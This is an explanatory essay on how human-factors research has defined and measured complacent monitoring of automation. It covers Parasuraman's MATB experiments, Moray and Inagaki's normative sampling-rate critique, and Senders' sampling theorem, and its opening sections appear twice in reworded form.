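# Optimal sampling rates as the test of complacent monitoring of automation

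## Automation complacency and how it was first measured

Automation complacency is the term human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, use when someone supervising an automated system checks it too little and misses a failure. There is little dispute that operators look at a system less often as it proves reliable, and that they miss some failures. It is much harder to define "too little". Neville Moray, a psychologist, and Toshiyuki Inagaki, an engineer, argued that nobody can call an operator complacent without first working out how often an ideal observer would have looked. That rate depends on how fast the display changes, how likely a failure is, and what is lost by looking and by missing a failure. The early studies counted missed failures without calculating this ideal rate.

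An operator who supervises automation, such as a pilot flying on autopilot, mostly watches the instruments and has to notice when the automation goes wrong and step in. The eye resolves fine detail only near the point where it is aimed, so a pilot can't read the altimeter while reading the fuel gauge. Each look (one directed glance at a display or task area) takes time from other displays, and usually from other work. Operators therefore have to ration their looks without knowing when the next failure will come.

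Alarms reduce the work of monitoring, but an alarm can fail along with the equipment it guards. On 16 May 1976, the system that processed radar data at the Miami air traffic control centre failed for five minutes. The "display frozen" warning failed too, and the controllers saw an apparently normal picture. *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System Quarterly Report Number 76-1* (Billings, Lauber and colleagues, 1976) includes the case among its examples of reported hazards.

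### Complacency as a state of mind

The reporting system behind that document had begun work a month before the Miami failure. NASA ran it under an agreement with the Federal Aviation Administration, the US aviation regulator, and anyone in aviation could use it to report a hazard in confidence. It received 1,464 reports in its first three months, mostly from aircrew and controllers. Billings and colleagues already thought that growing automation, in the air and on the ground, had brought human problems, and that people might not fully understand their potential to cause serious trouble. They planned to search the reports for these problems.

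Analysts need categories to search reports, and complacency became one of them. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) gives the definition from the reporting system's coding manual: complacency is self-satisfaction that may lead to "non-vigilance based on an unjustified assumption" that the system is working properly. Later papers usually trace this wording to the 1976 quarterly report, which does not contain it. Earl Wiener, a human-factors researcher who wrote widely on cockpit automation, asked in the title of a 1981 seminar paper whether the term was useful for air safety. In that paper he defined complacency as "a psychological state characterized by a low index of suspicion".

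Both definitions describe states of mind, self-satisfaction and low suspicion, which a flight recorder cannot capture. In NASA's definition, the observable part, non-vigilance, only "may" follow, and there is no guide to how much monitoring counts as vigilant. The word "unjustified" is a bigger problem. A pilot who assumes that a system is working when it has worked on every previous flight has some justification, and the definition sets no threshold at which that justification runs out. In practice, an analyst starts from the fact that a crew missed something and infers the attitude from that.

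SKYbrary, an online reference on aviation safety, lists overconfidence, contentment, a low index of suspicion and loss of situation awareness among the things that the literature has equated with complacency. It also reports critics' complaint that the concept is so poorly defined that anyone can interpret it as they like. Complacency can also be hard to identify from incident reports. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019), a review for the research organisation MITRE, describes an analysis by Debra Jones and Mica Endsley of 143 incidents from NASA's files, dating from 1986 to 1992. They found that failure to monitor was the main problem and that its most frequent cause was distraction by another task, which they counted separately from over-reliance on automation. Either cause can produce the same missed reading, and a written report may not contain enough detail to tell which one did.

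Indramani Singh, Robert Molloy and Raja Parasuraman, who also worked on the first experiments, wrote a questionnaire to measure "complacency potential". Respondents rated 20 statements about everyday automation on a five-point scale, for instance that cash machines save people time compared with bank tellers, and the total was their score. Gawron also reports a later test of the questionnaire, in which Lawrence Prinzel and colleagues gave it to 40 undergraduates, who then did a simulated flight task with an automated component. High scorers were worse at monitoring the automation. They were also worse at manual tracking, which fits poorly with the idea that complacent people neglect the automated task and put their effort into the rest. Scores on the questionnaire also correlated at 0.71 with scores on another about everyday lapses, such as failing to notice road signs. It seems quite possible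 that the scale measures absent-mindedness as much as trust in machines.

### The Multi-Attribute Task Battery

The alternative was to define complacency by performance, which required automation that would fail on a schedule researchers controlled. Comstock and Arnegard (1992) supplied a suitable program, the Multi-Attribute Task Battery (MATB), in *The multi-attribute task battery for human operator workload and strategic behavior research*. MATB runs on a desktop computer and simulates a flight crew's work in a form simple enough for non-pilots. An experimenter can have the participant perform its tasks or automate them.

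Parasuraman and colleagues used a revised version with three simultaneous tasks, each in its own window on a 14-inch screen. In the tracking task, the participant used a joystick to hold a drifting circular target in the centre of a window. In the fuel task, the participant kept two main tanks at a set level by switching on pumps from several supply tanks. The pumps ran at different rates, and occasionally one failed for a minute. In the engine-monitoring task, four gauges showed temperatures and pressures, each with a pointer that moved continuously around the middle of its scale. During a malfunction, one pointer moved around a point away from the middle.

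Participants always did the tracking and fuel management by hand, while the software handled most malfunctions on the gauges. When it detected one, a red light came on above the gauges, the participant's response keys were disabled, and the pointer returned to normal within four seconds. When the automation failed, the green "OK" light stayed on and the only sign of the malfunction was a shift in the pointer, which the participant had to spot before pressing the key for that gauge.

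A correct press immediately returned the pointer to the centre and held it there for 1.5 seconds as confirmation. If the participant did not press, the program reset the gauge ten seconds after the malfunction began. This ten-second period is the detection window, the time a failure stays visible or correctable before it counts as missed. Participants received no notice of a miss, so someone who had been busy with the fuel pumps for those ten seconds would look back at four normal gauges and a green light, with no way of knowing that a gauge had failed.

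This affects how the results should be interpreted. People can learn from experience how often a machine fails only if they find out about its failures, and the participants found out only about the ones they caught.

### Constant and variable reliability

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) was the first full journal account. It covered two experiments with a total of 40 participants. The 1992 report had already described the main experiment, which had 24 participants aged 19 to 43, and most of the procedural detail comes from that report.

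The design drew on the psychologist Ellen Langer's proposal that people often form a fixed view of a device when they first meet it, and that this view hardens each time the device behaves the same way. Parasuraman and colleagues reasoned that automation with constant reliability should produce this mindset, while automation with changing reliability should keep people open to the possibility of failure. They expected the two groups to perform equally well at first and then diverge.

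Automation reliability here means the share of malfunctions that the automation handles correctly without the operator. Sixteen malfunctions occurred at unpredictable moments in every ten-minute block. The automation handled 14 of the 16 correctly (87.5%) in every block for half of the constant-reliability group, and 9 (56.25%) for the other half. It alternated between those two levels from block to block for the variable-reliability group. Each participant completed four sessions of three blocks, two hours in total. The experimenters switched the automation off for the last two blocks to imitate a catastrophic failure.

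Over any pair of blocks, the variable group had to deal with nine failures, the same as the average across the two halves of the constant group. The two groups therefore faced nearly the same number of failures, but spread differently.

Participants first practiced the three tasks manually for ten minutes, with instructions to give them equal attention. The experimenters then told them that the monitoring task would be automated and that they should focus on tracking and fuel management. They added that the automation was not completely reliable, and that participants had to supervise it and respond to any malfunction it missed. Participants therefore had to divide their attention without being told how much missing a gauge malfunction mattered compared with tracking a target poorly.

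On average, participants with constant-reliability automation detected 33% of its failures, and those with variable-reliability automation detected 82%. The gap was not statistically significant in the first block, but it was in each of the next eleven. The 1993 paper puts its onset at about 20 minutes. The constant-reliability group improved when the automation shut down altogether, but it never caught up with the other group.

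Parasuraman and colleagues considered several other explanations. Reaction times did not differ, so the variable group was not trading speed for accuracy. Both groups had detected malfunctions at similarly high rates under manual control, so the variable group had not started with better observers. Tracking and fuel scores were also about the same in both groups, so the variable group did not seem to be detecting more malfunctions by neglecting its other work. They believed they had found the first empirical evidence, free of such confounds, of complacency affecting performance.

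The last of those checks is weaker than it looks. Scores on the other two tasks show only indirectly where someone's attention went, and the fuel score was noisy. In a companion experiment in the same report, the authors attributed the lack of a significant effect on that score to very high variability between people. A few extra looks at the gauges each minute might well have lowered the variable group's scores too little to detect.

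The researchers were somewhat surprised that people in the constant group caught about the same share of the faults left to them whether the automation caught 56% of malfunctions or 87.5%, with no significant difference between the two. The less reliable automation left them seven faults every ten minutes rather than two, which might be expected to make them watch more closely and catch a larger share. I would be cautious about reading much into this result.

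## Automation complacency and how it was first measured

Automation complacency, a term from human-factors research (the study of how humans work with machines), means checking an automated system too little while supervising it and so missing a failure. There is little dispute that operators look at a system less often as it proves reliable, and that they miss some failures. It is much harder to settle how little checking is too little. Neville Moray, a psychologist, and Toshiyuki Inagaki, an engineer, argued that nobody can call an operator complacent without first working out how often an ideal observer would have looked, given how fast the display changes, how likely a failure is, the burden of each look, and the harm from a missed failure. The early studies had no such figure and instead counted missed failures.

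The job of an operator who supervises automation, such as a pilot flying on autopilot, is to watch the instruments, notice when the automation has gone wrong, and step in. But the eye resolves fine detail only near the point of gaze, so a pilot who is reading a fuel gauge cannot read the altimeter at the same time. Each look (one directed glance at a display or task area) takes time from other displays, and usually from other work. Operators therefore have to ration their looks without knowing when the next failure will come.

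Alarms relieve operators of some monitoring, but an alarm can fail along with the equipment it covers. On 16 May 1976, the system that processed radar data at the Miami air traffic control centre failed for five minutes. The "display frozen" warning failed too, and the controllers saw an apparently normal picture. Billings, Lauber and colleagues (1976) included the case among their examples of reported hazards in *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System Quarterly Report Number 76-1*.

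### Complacency as a state of mind

The reporting system behind that document had begun work a month before the Miami failure. NASA ran it under an agreement with the Federal Aviation Administration, the US aviation regulator, and anyone in aviation could use it to report a hazard in confidence. It received 1,464 reports in its first three months, mostly from aircrew and controllers. Billings and colleagues already thought that growing automation, in the air and on the ground, had brought human problems, and that people might not fully understand how serious these could become. They planned to search the reports for such problems.

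Complacency became one of the categories analysts used to search reports. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) gives the definition from the system's coding manual, in which complacency is self-satisfaction that may lead to "non-vigilance" because the person makes an "unjustified assumption" that all is well with the system. Later papers usually trace this wording to the 1976 quarterly report, which does not contain it. Earl Wiener, a human-factors researcher who wrote widely on cockpit automation, defined complacency in a 1981 seminar paper as "a psychological state characterized by a low index of suspicion". He asked in the paper's title whether the term was useful for air safety at all.

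Both definitions describe mental states, self-satisfaction and low suspicion, which a flight recorder can't capture. In NASA's definition, the observable part, non-vigilance, is only something that "may" follow, and there is no guide to how much monitoring would count as vigilant. The word "unjustified" is a bigger problem. A pilot has some justification for assuming that a system is working if it has worked on every previous flight, and the definition sets no threshold at which that assumption becomes unjustified. In practice, analysts infer the attitude from the fact that a crew missed something.

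SKYbrary, an online reference on aviation safety, says the literature has equated complacency with overconfidence, a low index of suspicion and loss of situation awareness, among other things. It also reports critics' complaint that the concept is so poorly defined that anyone can interpret it as they like. Gawron (2019), in *Nothing Can Go Wrong*, a review for the research organisation MITRE, describes an analysis by Debra Jones and Mica Endsley of 143 incidents from NASA's files, dating from 1986 to 1992. The main problem they found was failure to monitor, and its most frequent cause was distraction by another task, which they counted separately from over-reliance on automation. Incident data are hard to use as evidence of complacency because either cause can produce the same missed reading, and a written report may not contain enough information to tell them apart.

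Indramani Singh, Robert Molloy and Raja Parasuraman, who also worked on the first experiments, wrote a questionnaire on attitudes to automation. Respondents rated 20 statements, such as that cash machines save people time compared with bank tellers, on a five-point scale, and the total measured their "complacency potential". Gawron also reports a later test in which Lawrence Prinzel and colleagues gave 40 undergraduates the questionnaire and a set of simulated flight tasks, one of them automated. High scorers were worse at monitoring the automation. They were also worse at manual tracking, which doesn't fit well with the idea that complacent people neglect the automated task and put their effort into the others. Complacency scores also correlated at 0.71 with scores on a questionnaire about everyday lapses, such as failing to notice road signs. It seems quite possible that the scale measures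 absent-mindedness as much as trust in machines.

### The Multi-Attribute Task Battery

The alternative was to define complacency by performance, which required automation that would fail on a schedule researchers controlled. Comstock and Arnegard (1992) supplied a suitable program, the Multi-Attribute Task Battery (MATB), in *The multi-attribute task battery for human operator workload and strategic behavior research*. The program runs on a desktop computer and simulates the work of a flight crew in a form simple enough for non-pilots. An experimenter can assign its tasks to the participant or to the software.

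Parasuraman and colleagues ran three of the tasks at once, each in its own window on a 14-inch screen. In the tracking task, the participant used a joystick to keep a drifting circular target in the centre of a window. In the fuel task, the participant kept two main tanks at a set level by switching on pumps from several supply tanks. The pumps ran at different rates, and occasionally one stopped working for a minute. In the engine-monitoring task, four gauges showed temperatures and pressures. Each gauge's pointer moved continuously around the middle of its scale, and a malfunction shifted the centre of one pointer's movement away from the middle.

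Participants always did the tracking and fuel management by hand, while the software handled most malfunctions on the gauges. When it detected one, a red light came on above the gauges, the participant's response keys stopped working, and the software corrected the fault in four seconds. When the automation failed, the green "OK" light stayed on, and the only sign of the malfunction was a shift in the pointer. The participant had to notice the shift and press the key for that gauge.

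A correct press immediately returned the pointer to the centre, where it stayed still for a second and a half as confirmation. If no press came, the program reset the gauge ten seconds after the malfunction began. Those ten seconds are the detection window, the time for which a failure stays visible or correctable before it counts as missed. The procedure included no notice of a miss, so a participant who had been busy with the fuel pumps for those ten seconds would look back at normal gauges and a green light, unaware that anything had happened. Because participants found out only about the failures they caught, they could not learn from experience how often the machine failed.

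### Constant and variable reliability

The standard account of the results is *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), which covers two experiments with 40 participants in all. The 1992 report had already described the main experiment, with 24 adults aged 19 to 43, and most of the procedural detail comes from that report.

The design drew on the psychologist Ellen Langer's proposal that people often form a fixed view of a device when they first encounter it, and that the view hardens each time they encounter it again in the same way. Parasuraman and colleagues reasoned that automation with constant reliability should produce this mindset, while automation with varying reliability should keep people open to the possibility of failure. They expected the two groups to perform similarly at first and then diverge.

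Automation reliability here means the share of malfunctions that the automation handles correctly without the operator. Sixteen malfunctions occurred at unpredictable moments in every ten-minute block. For half of the constant-reliability group, the automation handled 14 of the 16 (87.5%) in every block, and for the other half it handled 9 (56.25%). For the variable-reliability group, it alternated between those two levels from one block to the next. The variable group therefore had nine failures to deal with over any two consecutive blocks, which is also the average across the two halves of the constant group. Each participant completed four sessions of three blocks, two hours in total. The experimenters switched the automation off for the last two blocks to imitate a catastrophic failure.

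Participants first practiced the three tasks manually for ten minutes, with instructions to give each equal attention. The experimenters then told them that software would take over the monitoring and that they should focus on tracking and fuel management. Because the automation was not completely reliable, participants also had to supervise it and respond to any malfunction it missed. They therefore had to divide their attention, but the published instructions did not specify how to weigh a missed gauge malfunction against poor tracking.

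On average, participants with constant-reliability automation detected 33% of its failures, while those with variable-reliability automation detected 82%. The gap was not statistically significant in the first block, but it was in each of the next eleven. The 1993 paper puts the onset at about 20 minutes. When the automation shut down altogether, the constant group improved but never caught up with the variable group.

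Parasuraman and colleagues considered several other explanations. Reaction times did not differ, so the variable group was not trading speed for accuracy. Both groups had detected malfunctions at similarly high rates under manual control, so the variable group had not started with better observers. It also did not seem to be neglecting the other tasks to detect more malfunctions, because tracking and fuel scores showed no significant difference. The researchers believed they had the first empirical evidence, free of such confounds, that complacency affected performance.

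The last of those checks is weaker than it looks, because scores on the other two tasks show only indirectly where someone's attention went, and the fuel score was noisy. In a companion experiment in the same report, the authors found no significant effect on the fuel score and attributed this to very high variability between people. A few extra looks at the gauges each minute might well have lowered the variable group's scores too little to detect.

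Within the constant group, it made no significant difference whether the automation caught 56.25% or 87.5% of malfunctions, which the authors found somewhat surprising. One might expect people to watch a machine more closely, and so catch a larger share of the faults it misses, when it misses seven every ten minutes rather than two. However, the comparison rests on little data. If the groups were of equal size, each had six people, and those with the more reliable automation had only two failures to catch in each block, so a single miss halved a person's score for that block.

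In the other experiment, participants had only the engine monitoring to do. They detected nearly all the failures within ten seconds, regardless of how reliable the automation was. This rules out the explanation that the main result occurred because the displaced pointers were too hard to see or vanished too soon. The constant-reliability group's poor detection depended on having other tasks to do at the same time.

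### Complacency as missed failures

These experiments gave researchers a definition of complacency that did not rely on self-reports. By this definition, a person shows complacency when they detect malfunctions less often, or more slowly, under automation than they detect the same malfunctions under manual control. In the 1992 data, the evidence for complacency came only from accuracy, since reaction times did not differ between the groups.

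Counting key presses made within ten seconds was a clear improvement on the measures available before. In the companion experiment, for example, Parasuraman and colleagues estimated how closely people supervised an automated task by asking them, after some of the blocks, which deviations they had noticed. Participants reported half of the deviations in tracking, 40% of those in monitoring and a quarter of those in fuel management. These figures depend on what people remembered as well as what they saw. Key presses do not depend on memory in that way, and another laboratory can count them by the same method.

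Later work continued to emphasize missed failures. Singh, Tiwari and Singh tested 120 non-pilots on a similar simulation with different amounts of training, and defined automation-induced complacency as the inability to detect an automation malfunction. In a broader survey of how people use automation, Parasuraman and Riley classed over-reliance as "misuse" and treated monitoring failures as one of its results.

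Under the older definition, NASA's analysts were supposed to find that the operator's assumption was unjustified, however hard that was to establish. The new definition dropped that condition and relied on a count of misses, which doesn't take into account how much watching the situation called for. Moray and Inagaki later objected that a sensible observer would also miss some failures. The experiments could not answer this objection because Parasuraman and colleagues recorded key presses but not eye movements. A participant who missed a failure may not have looked at the gauges during those ten seconds, or may have looked straight at the displaced pointer without taking it in. Nobody counted how often participants looked at the gauges until other researchers repeated the experiment with an eye tracker.

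## Why a missed failure does not prove complacent monitoring

Parasuraman and colleagues measured missed failures and concluded that their participants had been complacent. Moray and Inagaki objected to that inference in *Attention and complacency* (2000), and Moray returned to the issue in a short paper, *Monitoring, complacency, scepticism and eutactic behaviour* (2003). Their objection would apply even if every detection score in the experiments were correct.

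### From missed signals to looking

An operator can look at only one display at a time, so if a failure begins and ends between two looks at a display, the operator will not see it.

Even an operator who distributes looks as well as possible can miss failures. Suppose a control room has 40 equally important displays and each takes half a second to read. A full round takes 20 seconds. If failures stay visible for only 10 seconds, the operator will miss half of them. Rearranging the looks won't help, because an extra look at one display means one fewer look at another.

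Calling someone complacent is a claim about how they watched, so the evidence must be about that too. Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, state Moray's point: "Complacency implies under-sampling, not missed signals." To sample a display is to look at it. Under-sampling can cause a miss, but someone who samples adequately can also miss a failure because of the chance timing of their looks, and the miss alone doesn't show which happened.

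To under-sample is to check the automation less often than some standard rate. Moray and Inagaki use the normative rate, which is how often an ideal observer would sample. An experiment that doesn't establish this rate cannot prove that its participants were complacent, although they may have been.

The argument depends largely on the claim that an optimal observer misses signals, which does not hold for every task. In MATB, someone who looked at the gauges at least once in every ten-second detection window would catch every failure, if one look was enough to spot a displaced pointer. Six looks a minute doesn't sound demanding, and participants who had only the gauges to watch caught nearly every failure.

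An optimal observer of MATB would therefore miss failures only under certain conditions. Looking that often might harm tracking and fuel management more than it helped with monitoring the gauges. The other tasks might make it impossible to space the looks evenly, or a single look might not be enough to detect a failure, since the pointers moved even when nothing was wrong. All of these seem plausible for a person steering a drifting target with a joystick, but somebody has to establish whether they are true of the task. Until then, it is unclear whether the best possible performance on MATB includes any misses. That uncertainty supports Moray and Inagaki's conclusion, although it weakens the general premise they used to reach it.

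### Complacent, eutactic and sceptical monitoring

Moray's 2003 paper sorts monitoring into three classes according to how the observer's sampling rate compares with the normative rate. A complacent observer looks less often than the normative rate, a eutactic observer looks as often, and a sceptical observer looks more often. "Eutactic" comes from the Greek for "well ordered". (Bagheri and Jamieson's chapter prints it as "eutectic", which is a term for a mixture with an especially low melting point.)

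None of these definitions mentions missed failures. They also count monitoring too often as an error, which the earlier definitions of complacency did not. A sceptical observer catches more failures but checks the automation at times when looking elsewhere would be more useful. If the experimenter scores only detections, that observer appears to be the best monitor.

A miss does little to distinguish the three classes, as a simple model shows. Let r be the sampling rate in looks per second, and w the detection window in seconds. Suppose that looks come at random moments, independently of one another and of the failures, and that any look during the window catches the failure. If we divide the window into n short slices of w/n seconds each, the chance of a look in any one slice is about rw/n, so the chance of no look in the whole window is about (1 − rw/n)^n. As n grows, this approaches exp(−rw),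 the share of failures the observer misses.

An observer who looks at random times, once every five seconds on average (r = 0.2), misses about 13.5% of failures when the window is ten seconds (exp(−rw) = exp(−2)). The misses occur because some gaps between looks exceed ten seconds, even though the average gap is half that.

Perfectly regular looks at the same rate miss no failures, since no gap is longer than five seconds. Regular looks miss failures only when the interval between them exceeds the window, and the share missed is then 1 − rw. At one look every 20 seconds, a regular observer misses 50% of failures and a random one about 61%. Real monitoring probably falls between the two patterns, because people do not look at random, but the demands of their other tasks keep them from looking at perfectly regular intervals.

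Suppose the normative rate for some task is one look every five seconds on average, the looks fall at random, and the window is ten seconds. The table compares an observer who looks at that rate with one who looks half as often and one who looks twice as often.

| Monitoring | Average time between looks | Share of failures missed | Chance of missing at least one of 2 failures | Chance of missing at least one of 20 failures |
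|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complacent | 10 seconds | 36.8% | 60% | over 99.9% |
| Eutactic | 5 seconds | 13.5% | 25% | 95% |
| Sceptical | 2.5 seconds | 1.8% | 4% | 31% |

All three observers can miss the same failure. Over 20 failures, the eutactic observer will almost certainly miss at least one, and even the sceptical observer has nearly a one-in-three chance of doing so. In this example, the complacent observer is 2.7 times as likely as the eutactic one to miss a given failure, so a miss is a reason to suspect complacency but far too little to prove it.

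A long record of misses is much better evidence of how often someone looked than a single miss. If we treat each group in the 1993 experiment as a single observer who looked at random and caught every failure they looked at, the detection scores of 33% (constant reliability) and 82% (variable reliability) imply about one look every 25 seconds and one every 6 seconds. If the looks were evenly spaced, the intervals would be about 30 and 12 seconds. Either way, the gap is too large for unlucky timing to explain.

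These estimates hold only if the observer notices the failure on every look that falls within the window. If an observer notices a displaced pointer on only half of those looks, the share missed under random looking becomes exp(−rw/2), and the observer must look twice as often to achieve the same detection score. A person who looks every five seconds and notices half the time misses 36.8% of failures, the same share as a person who looks every ten seconds and always notices. Key presses alone therefore cannot show whether a person missed failures because they looked too rarely or because they looked and didn't notice.

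Even a perfect estimate of each group's sampling rate would not show whether the constant-reliability group was complacent. The variable-reliability group's score is evidence that people could watch the gauges more closely than the constant group did, but not that they should have. In Moray's terms, the constant group may have been complacent and the variable group eutactic, but the constant group may equally have been eutactic and the variable group sceptical. The two groups faced nearly the same number of failures on average. If the normative rate depended mainly on that number, it would have been similar for both, and at least one group was probably some way off it, but the detection scores do not show which.

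The best argument for reading the 1993 result as complacency without computing the optimal sampling rate is that the variable group detected more failures with no apparent loss in tracking or fuel management, so the constant group had no excuse for detecting fewer. But a small loss might not have shown up in the scores on those tasks.

### Blame and hindsight

Moray and Inagaki also objected that calling behaviour complacent blames the operator for failing to detect signals, when "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design". Aerossurance, an aviation safety consultancy, quotes this objection in its article *Complacency*.

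MATB is a small example of what they had in mind. A designer who wanted people to catch its automation's failures could have added an alarm, or a notice after each miss. The experimenters reasonably left these out because they wanted to study unaided monitoring, but an operator who lacks them in a cockpit or control room is working with someone else's design. If the displays need more checks than one person can make, telling that person to be less complacent will not make the extra checks possible.

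Hindsight makes the problem worse. An investigator knows when the failure happened, and so knows which gap between looks mattered, but the operator had no way of knowing this. The eutactic observer from the table, who looks once every five seconds on average, makes about 720 looks in an hour, and about 97 of the gaps between them last longer than ten seconds. Usually nothing fails during these long gaps, so nobody remarks on them. If a failure does begin and end within one, the investigator finds that the operator went more than ten seconds without looking at the instrument and missed the failure. This is consistent with optimal monitoring, even though it sounds damning.

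Aerossurance describes a similar problem in railway work. The UK's Rail Accident Investigation Branch analysed incidents going back to 2005 in which trains hit or nearly hit track workers. "Complacency and over familiarity" was the most common factor, appearing in 75% of cases. Aerossurance cautions that this figure depends on investigators having applied the category accurately and consistently, and that they may have used complacency as a convenient label. It also cites Gareth Lock's complaint that the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, a scheme for coding the causes of accidents, lists complacency as an adverse mental state but does not define it.

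One of the railway cases was a near miss close to Bessacarr, Doncaster, on 14 May 2015. That morning, a team had walked back from its work site without arranging for trains to stop. Nothing happened, so they assumed it would be fine to do the same after lunch, which is when the near miss occurred. All of them later agreed that complacency was a factor. This case is about a decision on protection, not how often anyone looked at a display, so Moray and Inagaki's argument does not apply directly. But the team took much the same risk on both walks, so if the decision was complacent after lunch, it was also complacent in the morning, even though only the second walk led to an investigation.

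Gemma Innes-Jones, a safety consultant, proposed in 2012 that investigators drop the label and instead describe how people perceive risk and how much they tolerate. People may fail to see a risk, or see it correctly and decide it is not threatening enough to stop them. These two failings call for different remedies. The rail investigators drew on her approach and concluded that a "more appropriate perception of the risks" might have prevented five of the incidents they studied. But investigators still have to say what an appropriate perception would have been, and they cannot work that out just from knowing that a train came. The same difficulty arises in judging that someone monitored "too little".

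### The folk-model dispute

Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel, who research safety and human error, attacked the concept more broadly. In *Human factors and folk models* (2004), they used automation-induced complacency as their main example of a folk model, by which they meant an explanation that borrows a familiar everyday idea and feels satisfying without identifying a mechanism.

Dekker and Hollnagel made three charges against folk models. The first was that these models replace one label with another instead of breaking a large concept into measurable parts. NASA, for example, defined complacency as "self-satisfaction", which is no easier to measure. The second was that folk models cannot be falsified. If an analyst infers complacency from a missed reading and then cites complacency to explain the miss, no observation could count against the explanation. The third was that people apply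 folk models to situations they were never meant for, such as when they use a finding about four gauges on a 14-inch screen to explain why aircraft crash. Dekker and Hollnagel recommended that researchers pay less attention to uncertain, inferred states of mind and more to characteristics of performance.

Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in 2008, defending three concepts that Dekker and his co-authors had criticised: situation awareness (roughly, knowing what is going on around you), mental workload and trust in automation. They argued that many experiments supported each concept, and that researchers could measure them through behaviour, physiology and people's own ratings, and could model them computationally. They also argued that the concepts were distinct from performance, so they could help to explain why an operator was struggling and to identify a remedy.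 For example, two operators might both miss a signal, one because of overload and the other because of misplaced trust, and they would need different remedies.

The defenders have a good case that the laboratory hypothesis is falsifiable, since the 1993 experiment tested a prediction that would have been wrong if the two groups had performed equally. This holds even though an investigator's use of "complacency" after an accident may be unfalsifiable.

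The reply is less effective against the charge of relabelling, at least for complacency, because evidence that trust is real and measurable does not show that a given level of monitoring was too low. To call monitoring complacent, one must know how much monitoring the machine warranted, just as calling trust misplaced requires knowing how much trust it warranted. Parasuraman and his co-authors could therefore be right that trust is a sound scientific concept, and Moray and Inagaki could also be right that nobody had yet demonstrated complacency.

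Moray's definition holds up better against all three criticisms. It reduces complacency to a comparison between a sampling rate that researchers can measure with an eye tracker and a normative rate that they can calculate. This comparison can show that a claim of complacency is false. The claim applies only to tasks for which someone has worked out the normative rate. The definition is also close to what Dekker and Hollnagel asked for, since looks are a characteristic of performance.

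Moray's scheme, however, keeps two words that describe attitudes. An operator may look less often than the normative rate because of fatigue, a badly placed display, or a colleague who keeps asking questions. The scheme classes the operator as complacent in each case, though the operator need not be self-satisfied. "Under-sampling" would be more accurate and would avoid some of the blame that Moray and Inagaki objected to.

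### Optimal monitoring in later definitions

By 2010, the researchers whom Moray and Inagaki had criticised were including a benchmark in their definition of complacency. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on complacency together with those on automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice without checking it properly. They found that the many definitions of complacency shared three features, which they adopted as a working definition. A person is monitoring an automated system, monitors it less often than "some standard or optimal value", and this has an observable effect on the system's performance, usually a missed or very late response to a failure.

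The second feature incorporates much of Moray and Inagaki's argument, since complacency now involves a shortfall in looking and a count of misses is no longer enough to show it. But the phrase "standard or optimal" allows comparison with a standard that differs from what an ideal observer would do. The standard might be the number of checks an operating procedure requires, or the rate at which a comparison group happened to look. If researchers take the variable-reliability group as their standard, the constant-reliability group falls short of it by definition, and they overlook the possibility that the variable-reliability group was sceptical.

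The third feature makes misses relevant again. An observer who looks half as often as the normative rate is complacent on Moray's definition whether or not anything fails, but on the 2010 definition only if the shortfall does some visible damage. The complacent observer in the table has a 40% chance of catching both of two failures, and so of avoiding the label by luck. This condition has a practical basis, since safety researchers care about monitoring chiefly because of its consequences, but it makes a judgement about someone's monitoring depend partly on when the machine happened to fail.

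In 2019, Stephanie Merritt and colleagues went further and defined complacency simply as sub-optimal monitoring of automation. They were writing a questionnaire to replace the "complacency potential" scale by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman. Several of the old items referred to technology that few people still used, and researchers had disagreed about which items belonged together. But Merritt's team wanted a new scale mainly because the theory of complacency had changed and they wanted questions that matched it.

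Neither work computes the optimal sampling rate that its definition requires. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed other people's experiments and did not derive an optimal rate for them. Merritt and colleagues used a questionnaire to measure a general disposition, and no single rate is optimal for automation in general. People's answers can show that they are reluctant to check machines, but whether that reluctance leads to sub-optimal monitoring depends on the machine. If the machine is very reliable, a reluctant person might check it at the optimal rate.

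Researchers still need to calculate the optimal sampling rate even when they measure looks directly. Bagheri and Jamieson repeated the MATB experiment with an eye tracker, so they knew how often participants looked at each task and how this changed over time. They wrote that they still could not conclude from these data whether the participants' sampling was adequate. For that, they needed a formal model of how often a person doing those three tasks should look at each one.

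## Sampling rates set by how fast a display changes

Bagheri and Jamieson needed a rule for calculating looks per second from the properties of a task. John Senders, a human-factors researcher, had developed one in the 1950s and 1960s, and later models of where people look still use parts of it. His rule depends only on how fast a display can change.

Earlier research had mostly described where people look without trying to predict it. In 1950, Paul Fitts and colleagues reported on the eye movements of 40 pilots during landing approaches, and argued that pilots look more often at instruments that are more important to the task. Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter (2018), in *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited*, write that Moray later suggested the pilots may have looked most often at the instruments with the fastest pointers, whether or not those were the important ones. Nobody could check this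 because Fitts's team had not recorded what the instruments were showing.

### The sampling theorem

Senders took his rule from a theorem about signals, which a swinging pointer can illustrate. Suppose the pointer traces a sine wave at 0.48 Hz, so that a full swing takes about 2.1 seconds, and someone looks at it every 2 seconds. Each look catches the pointer at a slightly earlier stage of its swing than the last. When plotted, the readings form a sine wave that takes 50 seconds per swing. An observer who had only those readings would conclude that the pointer was moving very slowly.

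The mistake arises because two sine waves can pass through the same set of readings. If the observer looks r times per second, a wave of frequency f gives the same readings as some wave of frequency r − f. Here r is 0.5 and f is 0.48, so the second wave has a frequency of 0.02 Hz. Looking more often raises the second wave's frequency. Once r is more than twice f, the second wave is faster than the real one, and an observer who knows the pointer never moves that fast can rule it out.

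A real pointer's movement is a mixture of many sine waves, and its bandwidth W is the highest frequency among them. If the observer looks more than 2W times per second, any other sine wave that would give the same readings has a frequency above W, so only one signal within the bandwidth fits. This is the sampling theorem, and 2W is the Nyquist rate. Strictly, the observer has to look slightly more often than 2W, because at exactly 2W every look could fall when a sine wave is passing through zero. For the 0.48 Hz pointer, the Nyquist rate is 0.96 looks per second, or one look every 1.04 seconds.

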